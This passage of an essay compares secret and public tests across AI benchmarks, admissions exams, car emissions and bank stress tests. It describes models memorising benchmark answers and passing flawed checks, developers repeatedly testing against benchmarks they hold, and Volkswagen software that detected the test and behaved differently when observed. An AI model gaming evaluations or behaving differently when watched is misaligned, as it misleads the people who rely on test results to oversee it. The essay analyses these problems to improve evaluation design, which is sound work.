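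OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could give details of both from a task's ID alone. The two problems made each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass checks that reject other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned an option that the checks required but the description left out, and correctly stated that the option was in a later version of the software.

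Publicity thus exposed both the faults and the answers, but the case is weaker evidence for either secrecy or disclosure than it seems. The fixes were in public code repositories before anyone built the benchmark, so keeping the benchmark secret would not have kept them out of training data. OpenAI had assembled the 500 tasks itself and could have audited them just as well if they had been secret. But publication allowed Zhu and colleagues to criticise the benchmark seven months before OpenAI gave it up. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

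### Who paid for FrontierMath and who had seen it

Evaluators often do business with the companies they test. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also supplies training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that this data may resemble the tests, which would favour Scale AI's clients. Readers can allow for such ties only if they know about them, and they did not know about FrontierMath's.

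Epoch AI presented the benchmark in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems. The mathematicians who wrote them had signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. Epoch's contract with OpenAI barred Epoch from naming OpenAI as its funder or revealing that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch could have told all the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but told only some.

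On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, a new version of the benchmark's paper thanked OpenAI for its "support". A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then objected that contributors had not known about the funding, and repeated a second-hand report that OpenAI had the problems and answers.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI confirmed in a reply that OpenAI had a large part of the problems and their solutions. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material. Besiroglu mentioned a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing one. Epoch later said it was still finalising this set of 50 problems, whose solutions OpenAI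 was not to receive.

Commenters on the post disagreed about how much harm this had done. One contributor asked how anyone could verify a promise not to train on the problems. Others pointed out that OpenAI could honor the promise and still run the test constantly, keeping whichever model design scored best. A competitor that had to ask Epoch for each score could not do that. But Epoch's lead mathematician believed that o3's score was genuine, and nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

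Epoch later tested the public version of o3 and got a lower score. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's possible explanations. OpenAI might have used better supporting software or more computing power, or the two tests might have used different problems, since one version of the set had 180 problems and the other had 290. The ARC Prize Foundation said the public version was a different model from the one it had tested before release. Any of these could innocently explain the gap, but readers without the problems and the transcripts could not tell which did.

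Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. An evaluator can evidently repair a secret test, and the many errors in Humanity's Last Exam show that public tests are not necessarily cleaner. But secrecy limits who can start a repair. FrontierMath had been in use for a year and a half by then, and OpenAI's ownership of most of the problems limited whom Epoch AI could show them to.

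An outsider found a fault in one of the few public problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that the first sample problem contained a formula that made no sense, and that apparently nobody had reported it. The problem's author agreed about the formula, but not that it made the whole problem meaningless, and Epoch corrected it. Such finds are hard to plan for. In 1981, for example, a student proved that the answer key of the PSAT, an American school exam, was wrong.

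### Contesting a secret score in court

People may have a legal right to contest a score that a government acts on. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged a system that rated them by their pupils' progress on tests. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with software it kept as a trade secret, and the district could dismiss teachers with low ratings.

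The district did not audit the calculations. A teacher who suspected a mistake could not repeat them, and even the teachers' expert, who saw far more of the code than a teacher could, failed to reproduce the scores. The district also would not promptly correct an error, because a correction meant rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' ratings.

The US Constitution forbids the government to take someone's property without due process of law, and a secure public job can count as property. A federal court in Texas rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims but allowed their due process claim to go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

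The court reasoned that if a public agency bases such decisions on a secret algorithm, the proper remedy is to end the policy rather than publish the software, which is a trade secret. On that reasoning, an agency can keep its scoring secret as long as it doesn't attach serious consequences to scores that the people affected cannot check.

This is awkward for AI tests because results often bind the developer, the party that should not see the questions. A developer would first have to show a protected interest in releasing its model, as the teachers had in their jobs. If it did, an expert acting for the developer could inspect the content in confidence, though the Houston expert's failure suggests that such an expert needs enough access to recompute the score. Due process also does not correct results that wrongly favour the developer. A developer that would contest a false alarm has no reason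 to contest a mistakenly low score on a dangerous-capability test, even though that error is worse for the public.

### What a published design would reveal

Truong and colleagues propose making a test's design public and keeping its content private, an approach they base partly on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The College Board, which owns the SAT, keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

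A published design exposes some serious faults, especially when a test covers less than its name suggests. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, law professor Christopher Yoo (2024) describes car seat belts that passed a crash test but failed when engineers moved the test weight, which changed the angle of the pull on the anchors. Anyone who knew how the original test placed the weight could have asked about other positions. Similarly, a reader who knows that all SWE-bench tasks come from 12 Python projects can see that the score is weak evidence of performance in other programming languages.

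A test's design can also give people reason to suspect errors in its content. The five-minute guideline for reviewers was a good reason to suspect mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam, but no one could tell from it which answers were wrong or how many.

Evidence that the test measures the right skill might not reveal errors in the answer key either. Suppose experts answer 90% of the questions correctly and students 50%, but the key is wrong for a fifth of the questions. By the formula above, the experts score 72% and the students 40%. The experts are still far ahead, so a published study comparing the two groups would look reassuring even though every score is too low by a fifth.

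| Fault | Example | Would a published design reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow coverage | All tasks come from 12 Python projects (SWE-bench) | Yes |
| Hasty review | Reviewers need spend only five minutes on an answer's reasoning (Humanity's Last Exam) | Yes, if the evaluator reports it |
| Wrong answers | Humanity's Last Exam | No |
| Checks that reject correct work | A required function name that the task never mentions (SWE-bench Verified) | No |
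| A grader that passes empty answers | τ-bench | Only if the design includes the grading code |
| A developer with special access | FrontierMath | Only if the design covers funding and access |

Truong and colleagues' definition of design does not cover funding and access, the last row of the table, though they separately ask for openness about who defines a benchmark and how its makers choose its parts. The FrontierMath case suggests adding a list of everyone who has the questions or the answers, which an evaluator can publish without putting the test at risk.

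Wrong answers in a secret test's answer key are harder to check for. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot analyse errors on individual questions in SEAL. An evaluator could help by publishing each model's result on every question, with the questions identified only by number. A question that strong models miss and weak ones get right is worth rechecking. OpenAI chose its 138 tasks in a similar way, by picking ones that o3 repeatedly failed. But these results only show which questions to check, and someone still has to read those questions.

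Supporters of full transparency would rather publish everything and add questions as the old ones leak into training data. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University, comes close to this. It releases its prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring code, so anyone can regrade an answer. But publishing everything allows the contamination that private content is meant to prevent, and new questions cost money.

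### Whether disclosure leads to correction

Publishing information does not ensure that anyone acts on it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways disclosure rules fail. The paper is about training data, but much of its argument also applies to tests.

Disclosure rules may require the wrong information for a particular check. California's disclosure law requires only a general summary of a model's training data, but finding out whether a particular document was in the data requires searching it. Similarly, a published test design is not enough to check an answer.

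Disclosed information may go unchecked. American food labels are a common model for AI disclosure, but in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

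True information may not improve anyone's behaviour. Home buyers in the United States can face 50 different disclosure forms, too many to take in. When labels had to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company was less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than too little.

Yoo also doubts that publishing an algorithm's code would solve the problem, because the code may be too complex to reveal how the system will behave. He wants developers to disclose how they tested the system. But he accepts that disclosure can help people game a system, as when website owners learn how a search engine ranks pages and climb the results without improving their sites.

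Public benchmarks have done better than food labels on some of these points. When FutureHouse checked Humanity's Last Exam, it had the questions themselves rather than a description of them, the skill to check them and a reason to do so. The exam's organisers then ran their own check. But correction can still be slow. Developers kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after the July 2025 criticism, and the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark.

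When an evaluator publishes a test's design but keeps its content secret, outsiders have to take the evaluator's word for the content, much as they do with a food label. Even a true account can mislead: three engineers did review each SWE-bench task, but at least 82 seriously faulty ones got through. Shen and colleagues recommend relying on intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and non-profit organisations, to analyse disclosures on the public's behalf. For a secret test, those intermediaries would need to see the questions and the answer key, because the published design is only the evaluator's own account.

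## School and professional exams: disclosure laws and secure tests

American testing companies faced this dispute over admissions exams long before AI evaluators did. In 1979, New York passed a law requiring them to publish their questions and answers after each exam. The companies warned that the law would raise fees and reduce the number of test dates, while supporters hoped it would expose bad tests. The two sides fought over it in court until the mid-1990s.

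### New York's truth-in-testing law

The Standardized Testing Act, usually called the truth-in-testing law, covers college and professional school admissions tests that applicants pay to take in New York. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2014) lists the SAT, the ACT, the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for graduate schools, the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) and several others. The law excludes civil service exams and tests that a school writes for its own use.

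The main duty is in section 342, which appears on the state senate's website as *Disclosure of test contents*. Within thirty days of releasing results, a testing company must file with the state's education commissioner:

- every question that counted towards the score
- the accepted answers
- the rules for converting raw marks into reported scores, with an explanation

The files are public records, so anyone can read them, including coaching firms. Within ninety days of filing, the company must offer each test taker a copy of the questions, their own answers, the correct answers and their raw score. It may charge no more than the direct cost. The test content is therefore secret until the exam and public soon afterwards.

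Questions that don't count towards the score stay secret. Testing companies use them to try out new material and to compare the difficulty of different versions of a test, called forms. According to the journalist David Owen, one thirty-minute section of the SAT consisted entirely of untried questions.

The law also lets a company delay disclosing forms used in small sittings. Each year, it may give these forms to at most 5% of a test's expected takers in New York, up to a maximum of 5,000 people. It must still file the forms within three years.

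The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the largest American testing organisation, produced both the SAT and the GRE and lobbied hard against the bill. In 1979, the Harvard Crimson's *Testing* reported that ETS predicted fewer test dates in New York and higher fees, perhaps nationwide, because each published question would need a replacement. The boards responsible for the medical and dental tests announced that they would stop testing in New York.

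Supporters thought disclosure would show how good the tests were and give free practice material to students who couldn't afford coaching. They did not believe the warnings about cost. Nader, in *Truth-in-Test Law Bodes and Ill Wind for SATs, ACTs*, wrote that, according to ETS's internal studies, only 5% of the SAT fee was spent on preparing questions, while about 25% was profit for ETS and its clients. An aide to the bill's sponsor suspected the two boards were threatening a boycott to win an exemption.

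### Errors that test takers found

After New York's law passed, ETS and several other testing organisations adopted similar disclosure nationwide, so a student in Florida could find a mistake in a disclosed test. In October 1980 about 830,000 pupils took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT. Question 44 of the maths section showed two pyramids with edges of equal length, one with four triangular faces and the other with four triangular faces and a square base. Pupils had to say how many faces would remain exposed if a triangular face of one were placed exactly against a triangular face of the other.

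The answer key gave seven, counting the two solids' faces and subtracting the two that were joined (4 + 5 − 2 = 7). Daniel Lowen, 17, had answered five and built a model to prove it, Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids* reported. Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* explains that when the solids are joined, two pairs of neighbouring triangles lie in the same plane, so each pair forms a single face. ETS raised about 240,000 scores by an average of one point. It had already used the same question on an SAT in 1979, before the law took effect.

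The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reported that a graduate student in mathematics then proved that a third answer was correct, but ETS refused to give credit for it.

In *Pyramid Power*, an ETS research report, Wainer (1981) examined almost 830,000 test takers' answers to this question and concluded that even a detailed statistical analysis would have given no clue to the mistake. So if an AI evaluator published each model's result on every numbered question but kept the questions secret, outsiders could miss some wrong answers in the key.

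In 1982, three New York pupils separately found another faulty SAT maths question, which Education Week (1982) called the fourth error in two years. In 2003, a teacher's complaint about a PSAT writing question led to higher scores for almost 500,000 students, according to Li's *PSAT scores raised to fix error* (2003). In *How A Compass Student Raised 50,000 SAT Scores* (2019), the tutoring firm Compass Prep describes a mistake that one of its tutors and his student found on that year's May SAT.

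Successful challenges were nevertheless rare. *New York Test-Disclosure Law Illegal, Judge Rules* (Walsh, 1990) cites an estimate from FairTest, a group that campaigns for testing reform, of hundreds of challenges to ETS tests in the law's first decade, of which about a dozen succeeded and four led to rescoring. Only about 6% of SAT takers paid the $10 fee to see their test, and the College Board said that most of them were high scorers from affluent families. Few people need to see their test, however, because one correct objection fixes the score of everyone who took it.

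### Test dates, costs and scores

As predicted, New York had fewer test dates by 1990, when the College Board offered the SAT four times a year there and six times elsewhere. *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law* (Walsh, 1990) reports that the Board blamed the cost of new questions, which it put at more than $300,000 for each disclosed form. A spokesman for the New York Public Interest Research Group, which had drafted the law, replied that the companies had cut the dates to punish the state.

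The cost of replacing SAT forms looks manageable by the College Board's own figure of $300,000 per form. Four forms a year cost $1.2 million, and about a million students took the test each year in the early 1980s, so the cost was a little over a dollar per student. Most of the money must have gone on reviewing questions, trying them out and assembling them into forms of equal difficulty, because writing them was cheap. One question writer told Owen that he thought he had been paid $15 for each, and at that rate $300,000 would buy 20,000 questions. The companies also earned money from disclosure by selling collections of old tests.

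The medical board kept offering the MCAT in New York, and about 3,170 people took it there in 1987. But by then a court had suspended the disclosure rules for that test.

Whether disclosure raised scores depends on what the companies did with the questions afterwards. Old tests are useful practice, but students still have to answer new questions in the exam. The greater danger is that a company reuses a disclosed question. In 1995 a federal court looked for research on reuse and found only one study, of the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), another ETS exam. Gordon Hale, Paul Angelis and Lawrence Thibodeau had published it in 1983. They expected that the effect of disclosure "should diminish to a negligible level" as more tests became public, and that colleges could eventually reuse disclosed questions in placement tests.

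The reasoning is that nobody can memorise an ever-growing pile of old questions. Suppose that a student would normally answer a share p of the questions correctly, and has memorised M of the N questions that are public. If a new test draws all its questions at random from the public ones, the student's expected gain is

(M ÷ N) × (1 − p)

A student who would otherwise answer 60% of questions correctly gains 16 percentage points by memorising 200 questions if 500 are public, but only 1.6 points if 5,000 are. The testing companies objected that Hale and colleagues had speculated beyond their data and had recommended reuse only for placement tests, where less is at stake than in admissions.

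### The copyright cases

The Association of American Medical Colleges, which owns the MCAT, sued New York as soon as the state passed the law. It argued that federal copyright law protected its questions, so a state couldn't order their publication. The state relied on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's value.

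After ten years, federal judge Neal McCurn sided with the medical colleges in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Carey* (1990). The association frequently reused questions, and McCurn found that disclosure would prevent this and so badly damage or destroy their value.

In *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that decision. Walter Haney, a testing expert for the state, had said it was "entirely conceivable" that the association could reuse disclosed questions, and had described statistical methods for adjusting the scores. The court held that this disagreement between experts needed a trial. It added that, given the law's good aims, a copyright owner might have to make some accommodation. In the meantime, New York could not enforce the law against the medical colleges.

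The College Board, ETS and the boards responsible for the GRE and TOEFL filed their own suit in April 1990, seeking to hold extra exams in New York without disclosing them. For several years the two sides avoided a ruling by agreeing that the plaintiffs would publish roughly as many test forms as before and could keep the additional ones secret. The arrangement broke down when the plaintiffs asked to publish fewer.

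McCurn ruled for the companies in *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki* (1995), largely because the state's own expert, Haney, testified that he would not recommend reusing disclosed questions without more research, though he still thought reuse was plausible. McCurn therefore treated disclosed questions as having lost most of their value. He also thought the law served important public concerns, so his temporary order was a compromise. Each year the companies had to disclose up to four SAT forms, two GRE forms and five TOEFL forms. They could keep any others secret if they warned in advance that applicants would not be able to see their papers. McCurn's second ruling in *College Entrance Examination Board v. Pataki* (1995) lowered the requirement for the GRE, which was moving to computers.

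These rulings did not finally decide the fair use question in either case. The legislature instead wrote very similar numbers into the law for the test year that began in 1996.

### What New York requires now

The version of section 342 that FindLaw lists as current on January 1, 2026 has separate terms for the best-known exams:

| Exam | Forms to disclose |
|---|---|
| SAT and ACT | Four a year if New York has seven or more regular test dates, three if it has four to six, and otherwise one for each date |
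| GRE General Test | Half of the forms used on regular dates, if there are at least two such dates |
| TOEFL | Five a year, or one for each regular date if there are fewer than five |
| MCAT | One every four years |

For the SAT, the GRE and TOEFL, the law defines a regular date as a major sitting on paper. The College Board moved the SAT to computers in the United States in 2024. Under a literal reading, the SAT therefore no longer has regular dates, and the law does not require the College Board to disclose any SAT forms, though a court might read it differently.

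Computerised tests have their own provision, but most of its requirements have lapsed. Companies that gave such tests in 1994 had to file the whole pool of questions in use that December, then smaller portions of later pools, equal to one, two and six paper forms. The last deadline was in September 1999. Under the New York State Senate's *Test subject review of computerized test* (2014), those companies must still let people review the questions and answers from the computerised tests they took, by a procedure that each company designs.

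This history complicates using the SAT as a model for AI tests. Truong and colleagues cite it as an exam with a public design and private questions, which is true of questions still in use. But for decades the College Board also published many used forms, and test takers could find the errors because they saw the questions.

### How reused questions leaked

Testing companies that kept their questions secret so they could reuse them also risked having them copied. Up to half of the MCAT's questions appeared in more than one version of the test. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls. v. Mikaelian* summarises a 1983 case against the owner of a coaching firm, who had taken the MCAT eight times, over 879 questions in his practice materials.

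Computerized testing made the problem worse. ETS gave the paper GRE only a few times a year, with new questions each time. In November 1993 it introduced an adaptive computer version, which chose harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. Applicants could take it on almost any day. No two applicants were supposed to get the same test, but that required a very large pool of questions.

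Kaplan, the largest test-preparation company, tested this assumption in 1994. It sent 22 employees to take the exam, most of them within a few weeks, and asked them to remember what they could. They reconstructed about 200 questions, or roughly nine per employee. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), this was 70% to 80% of the questions on the test.

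ETS had been using one pool at a time. According to FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, the first pool lasted from November 1993 to September 1994 and the second was in use until Kaplan came forward. ETS's own test developers had warned a year before the launch that people might memorise parts of the pool and combine what they knew. In May 1994, ETS falsely told a New York senate committee that it used many pools simultaneously, so outsiders could not have learned of the problem from its description of the test.

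ETS suspended the exam for the last week of December, limited the number of test days for most of 1995 and began to rotate its pools. It also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. In *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (1997), Judge J. Frederick Motz wrote that no reasonable person would have blamed Kaplan if it had simply reported the flaw to ETS. But Kaplan had also hired a public relations firm and advertised its discovery, and it stood to gain if the computerised exam was delayed. Motz left it to a trial to decide whether the copying was fair, but the two sides settled first. Kaplan paid $150,000 and promised not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again, according to *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998).

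Kaplan showed that a leak was possible, and a later leak by students showed how much scores could change. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) describes Chinese and Korean websites where people posted questions from the computerised GRE soon after taking it. The average score on the verbal section, scored from 200 to 800, rose by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea. Results from more than 40 other countries raised no suspicion. ETS's investigators found the posted questions, and graduate schools had complained that some students' English was much worse than their scores suggested, though better teaching might explain part of the rise.

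ETS went back to paper exams in China, South Korea and Taiwan, with two test dates in the following year. According to The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped*, it then spent four years and $12 million on a new version of the GRE, but abandoned it because there would not have been enough places for everyone who wanted to take it. Honest applicants also suffered, because universities could not tell their high scores from inflated ones.

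### Detroit Edison and the union's psychologist

In the year New York passed its law, the US Supreme Court decided a dispute over who may see a secret test. Detroit Edison, an electricity company, used aptitude tests to fill skilled jobs at a power plant. All ten employees who applied failed, so the company hired from elsewhere. The employees' union challenged the decision and asked for the tests, the answer sheets and the scores.

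The company gave the union its studies of how well the tests predicted performance, but refused to hand over the tests themselves because it feared the questions would reach future applicants. It offered to show the tests and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist of the union's choice, who would have to keep them secret, but the union turned this down.

The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, ordered the company to give the material directly to the union. The union had to return it and could not copy it or show it to employees who might take the tests. In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned that order. The Court doubted that the union could be punished for breaking the conditions, because it had not been a party to the enforcement case. The material could also leak by accident. Dissenting justices thought that the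 Board had balanced the competing interests reasonably and that the Court should have let the order stand.

The company's offer closely resembles auditor-only access for AI tests, except that the party challenging the test would have chosen the expert. An examiner whom the evaluator picks and pays is less convincing to a critic. The judgment also shows why a promise of confidentiality gives little protection unless someone can enforce it. OpenAI's verbal agreement not to train on FrontierMath was even weaker than the conditions the Court found inadequate.

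### Exams with public question pools

Some exams avoid the conflict by publishing their questions and answers in advance. Applicants for an amateur radio licence in the United States take a multiple-choice test drawn from a public pool. Federal rules require each test's pool to contain at least ten times as many questions as the test itself. The entry-level test has 35 questions from a pool of about 400, and the pass mark is 26. Volunteers revise the pool every few years and withdraw questions found to be faulty. The civics test for US citizenship also uses a published list of questions.

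Memorising is allowed, and it takes some work. An applicant who has learned a share m of the pool, and guesses among four options on the rest, can expect to get

m + (1 − m) ÷ 4

of the questions right. To reach 26 out of 35, or 74%, m has to be about 66%, which is some 260 questions. Someone who has learned the answers to 260 questions about frequencies, electrical safety and the rules of the airwaves knows much of what the licence is supposed to guarantee.

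A public pool of exam questions works under three conditions. The questions must cover most of what a person needs to know, so that learning the answers amounts to learning the subject. The exam should only have to establish a minimum, because ranking people who have all memorised the same pool would mainly measure diligence. Finally, an undeserved pass must do little harm. Medical schools could not select students this way, since they want to know how applicants handle problems they haven't seen.

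Most AI tests don't meet the first condition, because a model could learn 400 answers in training and be no better at anything else. Epoch AI's set of unsolved mathematical problems is an exception, since publishing the problems doesn't reveal their solutions.

### Human candidates and AI models

The security of exams for people depends on the limits of human memory. Kaplan needed about twenty people to copy most of one pool, and each brought back only a handful of questions. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep an exact copy of every question after a single test. The TOEFL argument for reuse also fails for AI models. In the formula above, the gain shrinks because N grows while M stays small, but a developer can train a model on all the public questions. M would then grow with N, and publishing more old questions would not make it safer to reuse them.

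Models are easier than people to test repeatedly. A person who takes an exam twice learns from the first attempt, so exam boards need a different form for the second. A model starts each attempt in the same state if it keeps no notes and its developer doesn't train it in between, so an evaluator can give it the same questions a hundred times and measure how much its answers vary. But a developer that has the questions can also make hundreds of private attempts with different versions of the model and submit the best, whereas a student has to pay for each attempt and wait for the next exam date.

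Leaks also spread further among models than among students. The websites that raised GRE scores in China and South Korea were accessible worldwide, but average scores in other countries did not change, presumably because few students there could read the sites or knew about them. A program that gathers training text from the web can collect pages in any language, and once a model has learned the answers, every copy of it has them.

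AI evaluators would also find it harder to pay for new questions. The College Board could spread $1.2 million a year over about a million students, or about $1.20 each. If an evaluator spent $300,000 on a test and used it on 30 models, the cost would be $10,000 per model. Exam boards can also replace an old question with one that is equally hard, because each year's 17-year-olds are about as able as the last, whereas AI models keep improving and need harder questions.

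School exams and AI tests differ most in who has a stake in the result. New York gave students copies of their tests because the scores affected their futures. The nearest equivalent for an AI test is to give a copy to the developer, the recipient most able to misuse it. Students who see an old SAT can't change their score on it and will face new questions next time, but a developer that sees an old test can train its next model on it. An evaluator could therefore safely copy New York's disclosure timetable only if it stopped using the questions it released.

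Students also look only for mistakes that lowered their own scores. Lowen complained because the key had marked his correct answer wrong, but the hundreds of thousands of pupils who got credit for the wrong answer had no reason to object. When the College Board dropped the faulty PSAT question in 2003, it raised some scores and lowered none. That was fair to the students, but on a test of dangerous abilities, the most important correction may be one that raises a model's score past the threshold, and the model's developer has no reason to request it.

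## Car emissions tests and bank stress tests

A company that expects a government test has more ways to prepare than a student, who can study for an exam or memorise leaked questions. The company can also redesign its product or rearrange its business around the test, and carmakers and banks have both had years to do so.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

American regulators approve new cars based on a laboratory test. A technician drives the car on rollers, following a schedule that gives the speed for every second, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The government publishes the whole schedule in federal regulations, so results are comparable between cars and any laboratory can repeat a test.

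From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software ran the controls on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, at full strength during a test and turned them down on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained in September 2015 that the software recognized a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. Steering was a useful signal because cars are tested on rollers, where the wheels spin but nobody steers.

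Security researchers who later analysed the software found another check in some versions. The car stayed in test mode as long as

L(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ U(t)

where d(t) is the distance covered t seconds after the start, and L(t) and U(t) lie just below and just above the distance in an official schedule. A driver in ordinary traffic soon leaves this band. Such a check needs a schedule that is known in advance and never changes. But a secret schedule would not have defeated the steering check, which any test on rollers could trigger.

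Outsiders found the fraud by testing the cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to fit portable analysers to three diesels. In 2014 the engineers reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of NOx on the road and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third, a BMW, mostly met the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but California's regulator tested them again and still found too much NOx. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

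Carmakers can also do well on a published test without fraud. The same research group estimated that new European cars emitted 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and 42% more by 2015. Much of the increase in this gap came from carmakers learning what the rules allowed, such as testing with a fully charged battery.

### Less predictable road tests

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it would also test cars under any conditions they might reasonably meet in normal use. It refused to say which conditions it would choose.

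The European Union added a road test for new models in 2017. Its public rules require a trip of 90 to 120 minutes, with roughly equal shares of town, country and motorway driving, within set limits of temperature and altitude. But the route, traffic and weather vary, so software can't identify the test by matching the trip to a stored curve. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of NOx on the road, and later up to 1.43 times, partly to allow for measurement error.

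In the same year, the EU began replacing its old laboratory schedule with a more realistic one, which is also public. The gap in carbon dioxide, measured by fuel meters in petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021, was about 20%. The earlier estimates used other data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a better procedure can narrow the gap without being secret.

Publishing a test procedure is different from publishing the exact conditions of the next test. Carmakers need to know the emissions limits and the range of conditions in which they must meet them, but they don't need to know in advance which route the tester will drive.

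### What the Federal Reserve published and withheld

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It invents a recession, estimates each bank's losses over nine quarters and calculates how far the bank's capital would fall. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, measured here as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Since 2020 the result has helped set a legal requirement called the stress capital buffer:

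buffer = starting capital − lowest capital in the test + four quarters of planned dividends

If a bank starts at 13%, falls to 9.5% and plans dividends worth 0.8%, its buffer is 4.3%.

The invented recession, or scenario, corresponds to the questions in an AI test, and the 21 models that turn it into losses correspond to the scoring rules. For years the Fed published the scenario and kept much of the scoring secret. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes the old arrangement and the proposed one. (The market shock is an extra part of the scenario for banks with large trading businesses.)

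| Part of the test | Old arrangement | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Final version by February 15 | Draft for comment around October 15, final version by February 15 |
| Models | Descriptions, key variables, some equations and sample loss rates | Every equation, variable and coefficient |
| Major changes to models | The Fed decides | The Fed publishes them for comment first |
| Date of the balance sheet tested | December 31 | September 30 |
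| Date of the trading positions tested | Between October 1 and March 1 | Any date in the year up to October 1 |
| Results for each bank | Public each June | Public each June |

Under the new dates, the Fed fixes which balance sheet it will test before the draft scenario comes out in October, so banks can't rearrange their holdings to suit the scenario. The disadvantage is that the balance sheet is a quarter older. The longer window for trading positions makes it harder for a bank to reduce its risks just for the day tested and then take them on again.

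### Why the Fed kept the full models secret

In 2019 the Fed decided to publish more about its stress-test models but not the complete equations. It warned in the Federal Register (2019) that with the complete equations, banks could change their results "without actually changing the risks they face".

Suppose the Fed's models project a 4% loss on one kind of loan and 2% on another, but the true losses in a recession would be 4% and 6%. A bank that knows this moves $20 billion from the first kind to the second. Its projected loss falls by $400 million, while its true loss rises by $400 million. If the models were accurate, the bank could improve its result only by becoming safer. The danger of disclosure therefore depends on how wrong the models are, which nobody knows in advance.

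The Fed also feared that banks would all move into the assets that fared best in its models, and would copy the models rather than assess their own risks. It called this a "model monoculture", in which one bad assumption could hurt every large bank at once.

Some commenters asked the Fed to give the extra details only to the banks. It refused because its practice is to tell banks only what it also tells the public about the test. AI evaluators face a similar request when a developer asks to see its model's graded answers.

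According to the Fed, publishing each bank's estimated losses from the first stress test in 2009 increased confidence, although many analysts had warned beforehand that it would destabilise the banking system. But estimated losses reveal much less about how to pass than the test's equations do.

There is little evidence on the effects of publishing a complete model. In 2019, a commenter argued that the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the US government took over in 2008, was useless because their regulator had published the full model. The Fed's 2025 proposal cites a study of the same test as an example of a model that had become outdated. Both explanations could be true, since a regulator that must publish and defend every change may stop making changes, but we can't separate the effects of gaming and neglect in this case.

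Banks also seem to have adjusted to the tests while the models were still mostly secret. The proposal cites Marcia Cornett and colleagues, who found that tested banks reported more capital in the quarter the test covered and less afterwards. Falk Bräuning and José Fillat found that large banks' portfolios had grown more alike under the tests. Full disclosure could still make both kinds of adjustment easier.

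### The banks' lawsuit and the 2025 proposal

Banks complained that their buffers jumped from year to year for reasons they couldn't check. On December 23, 2024, the Fed announced that it would propose publishing its models and averaging results. The next day, five business groups, including the Bank Policy Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce, sued the Fed in federal court in Ohio.

Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024) noted that the banks were not trying to abolish the tests. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and consider comments on them. The banks argued that the same requirement applies to models that determine a bank's legal obligations. The Spokesman-Review reported that they wanted the court to declare the models and scenarios of the 2024, 2025 and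 2026 tests unlawful.

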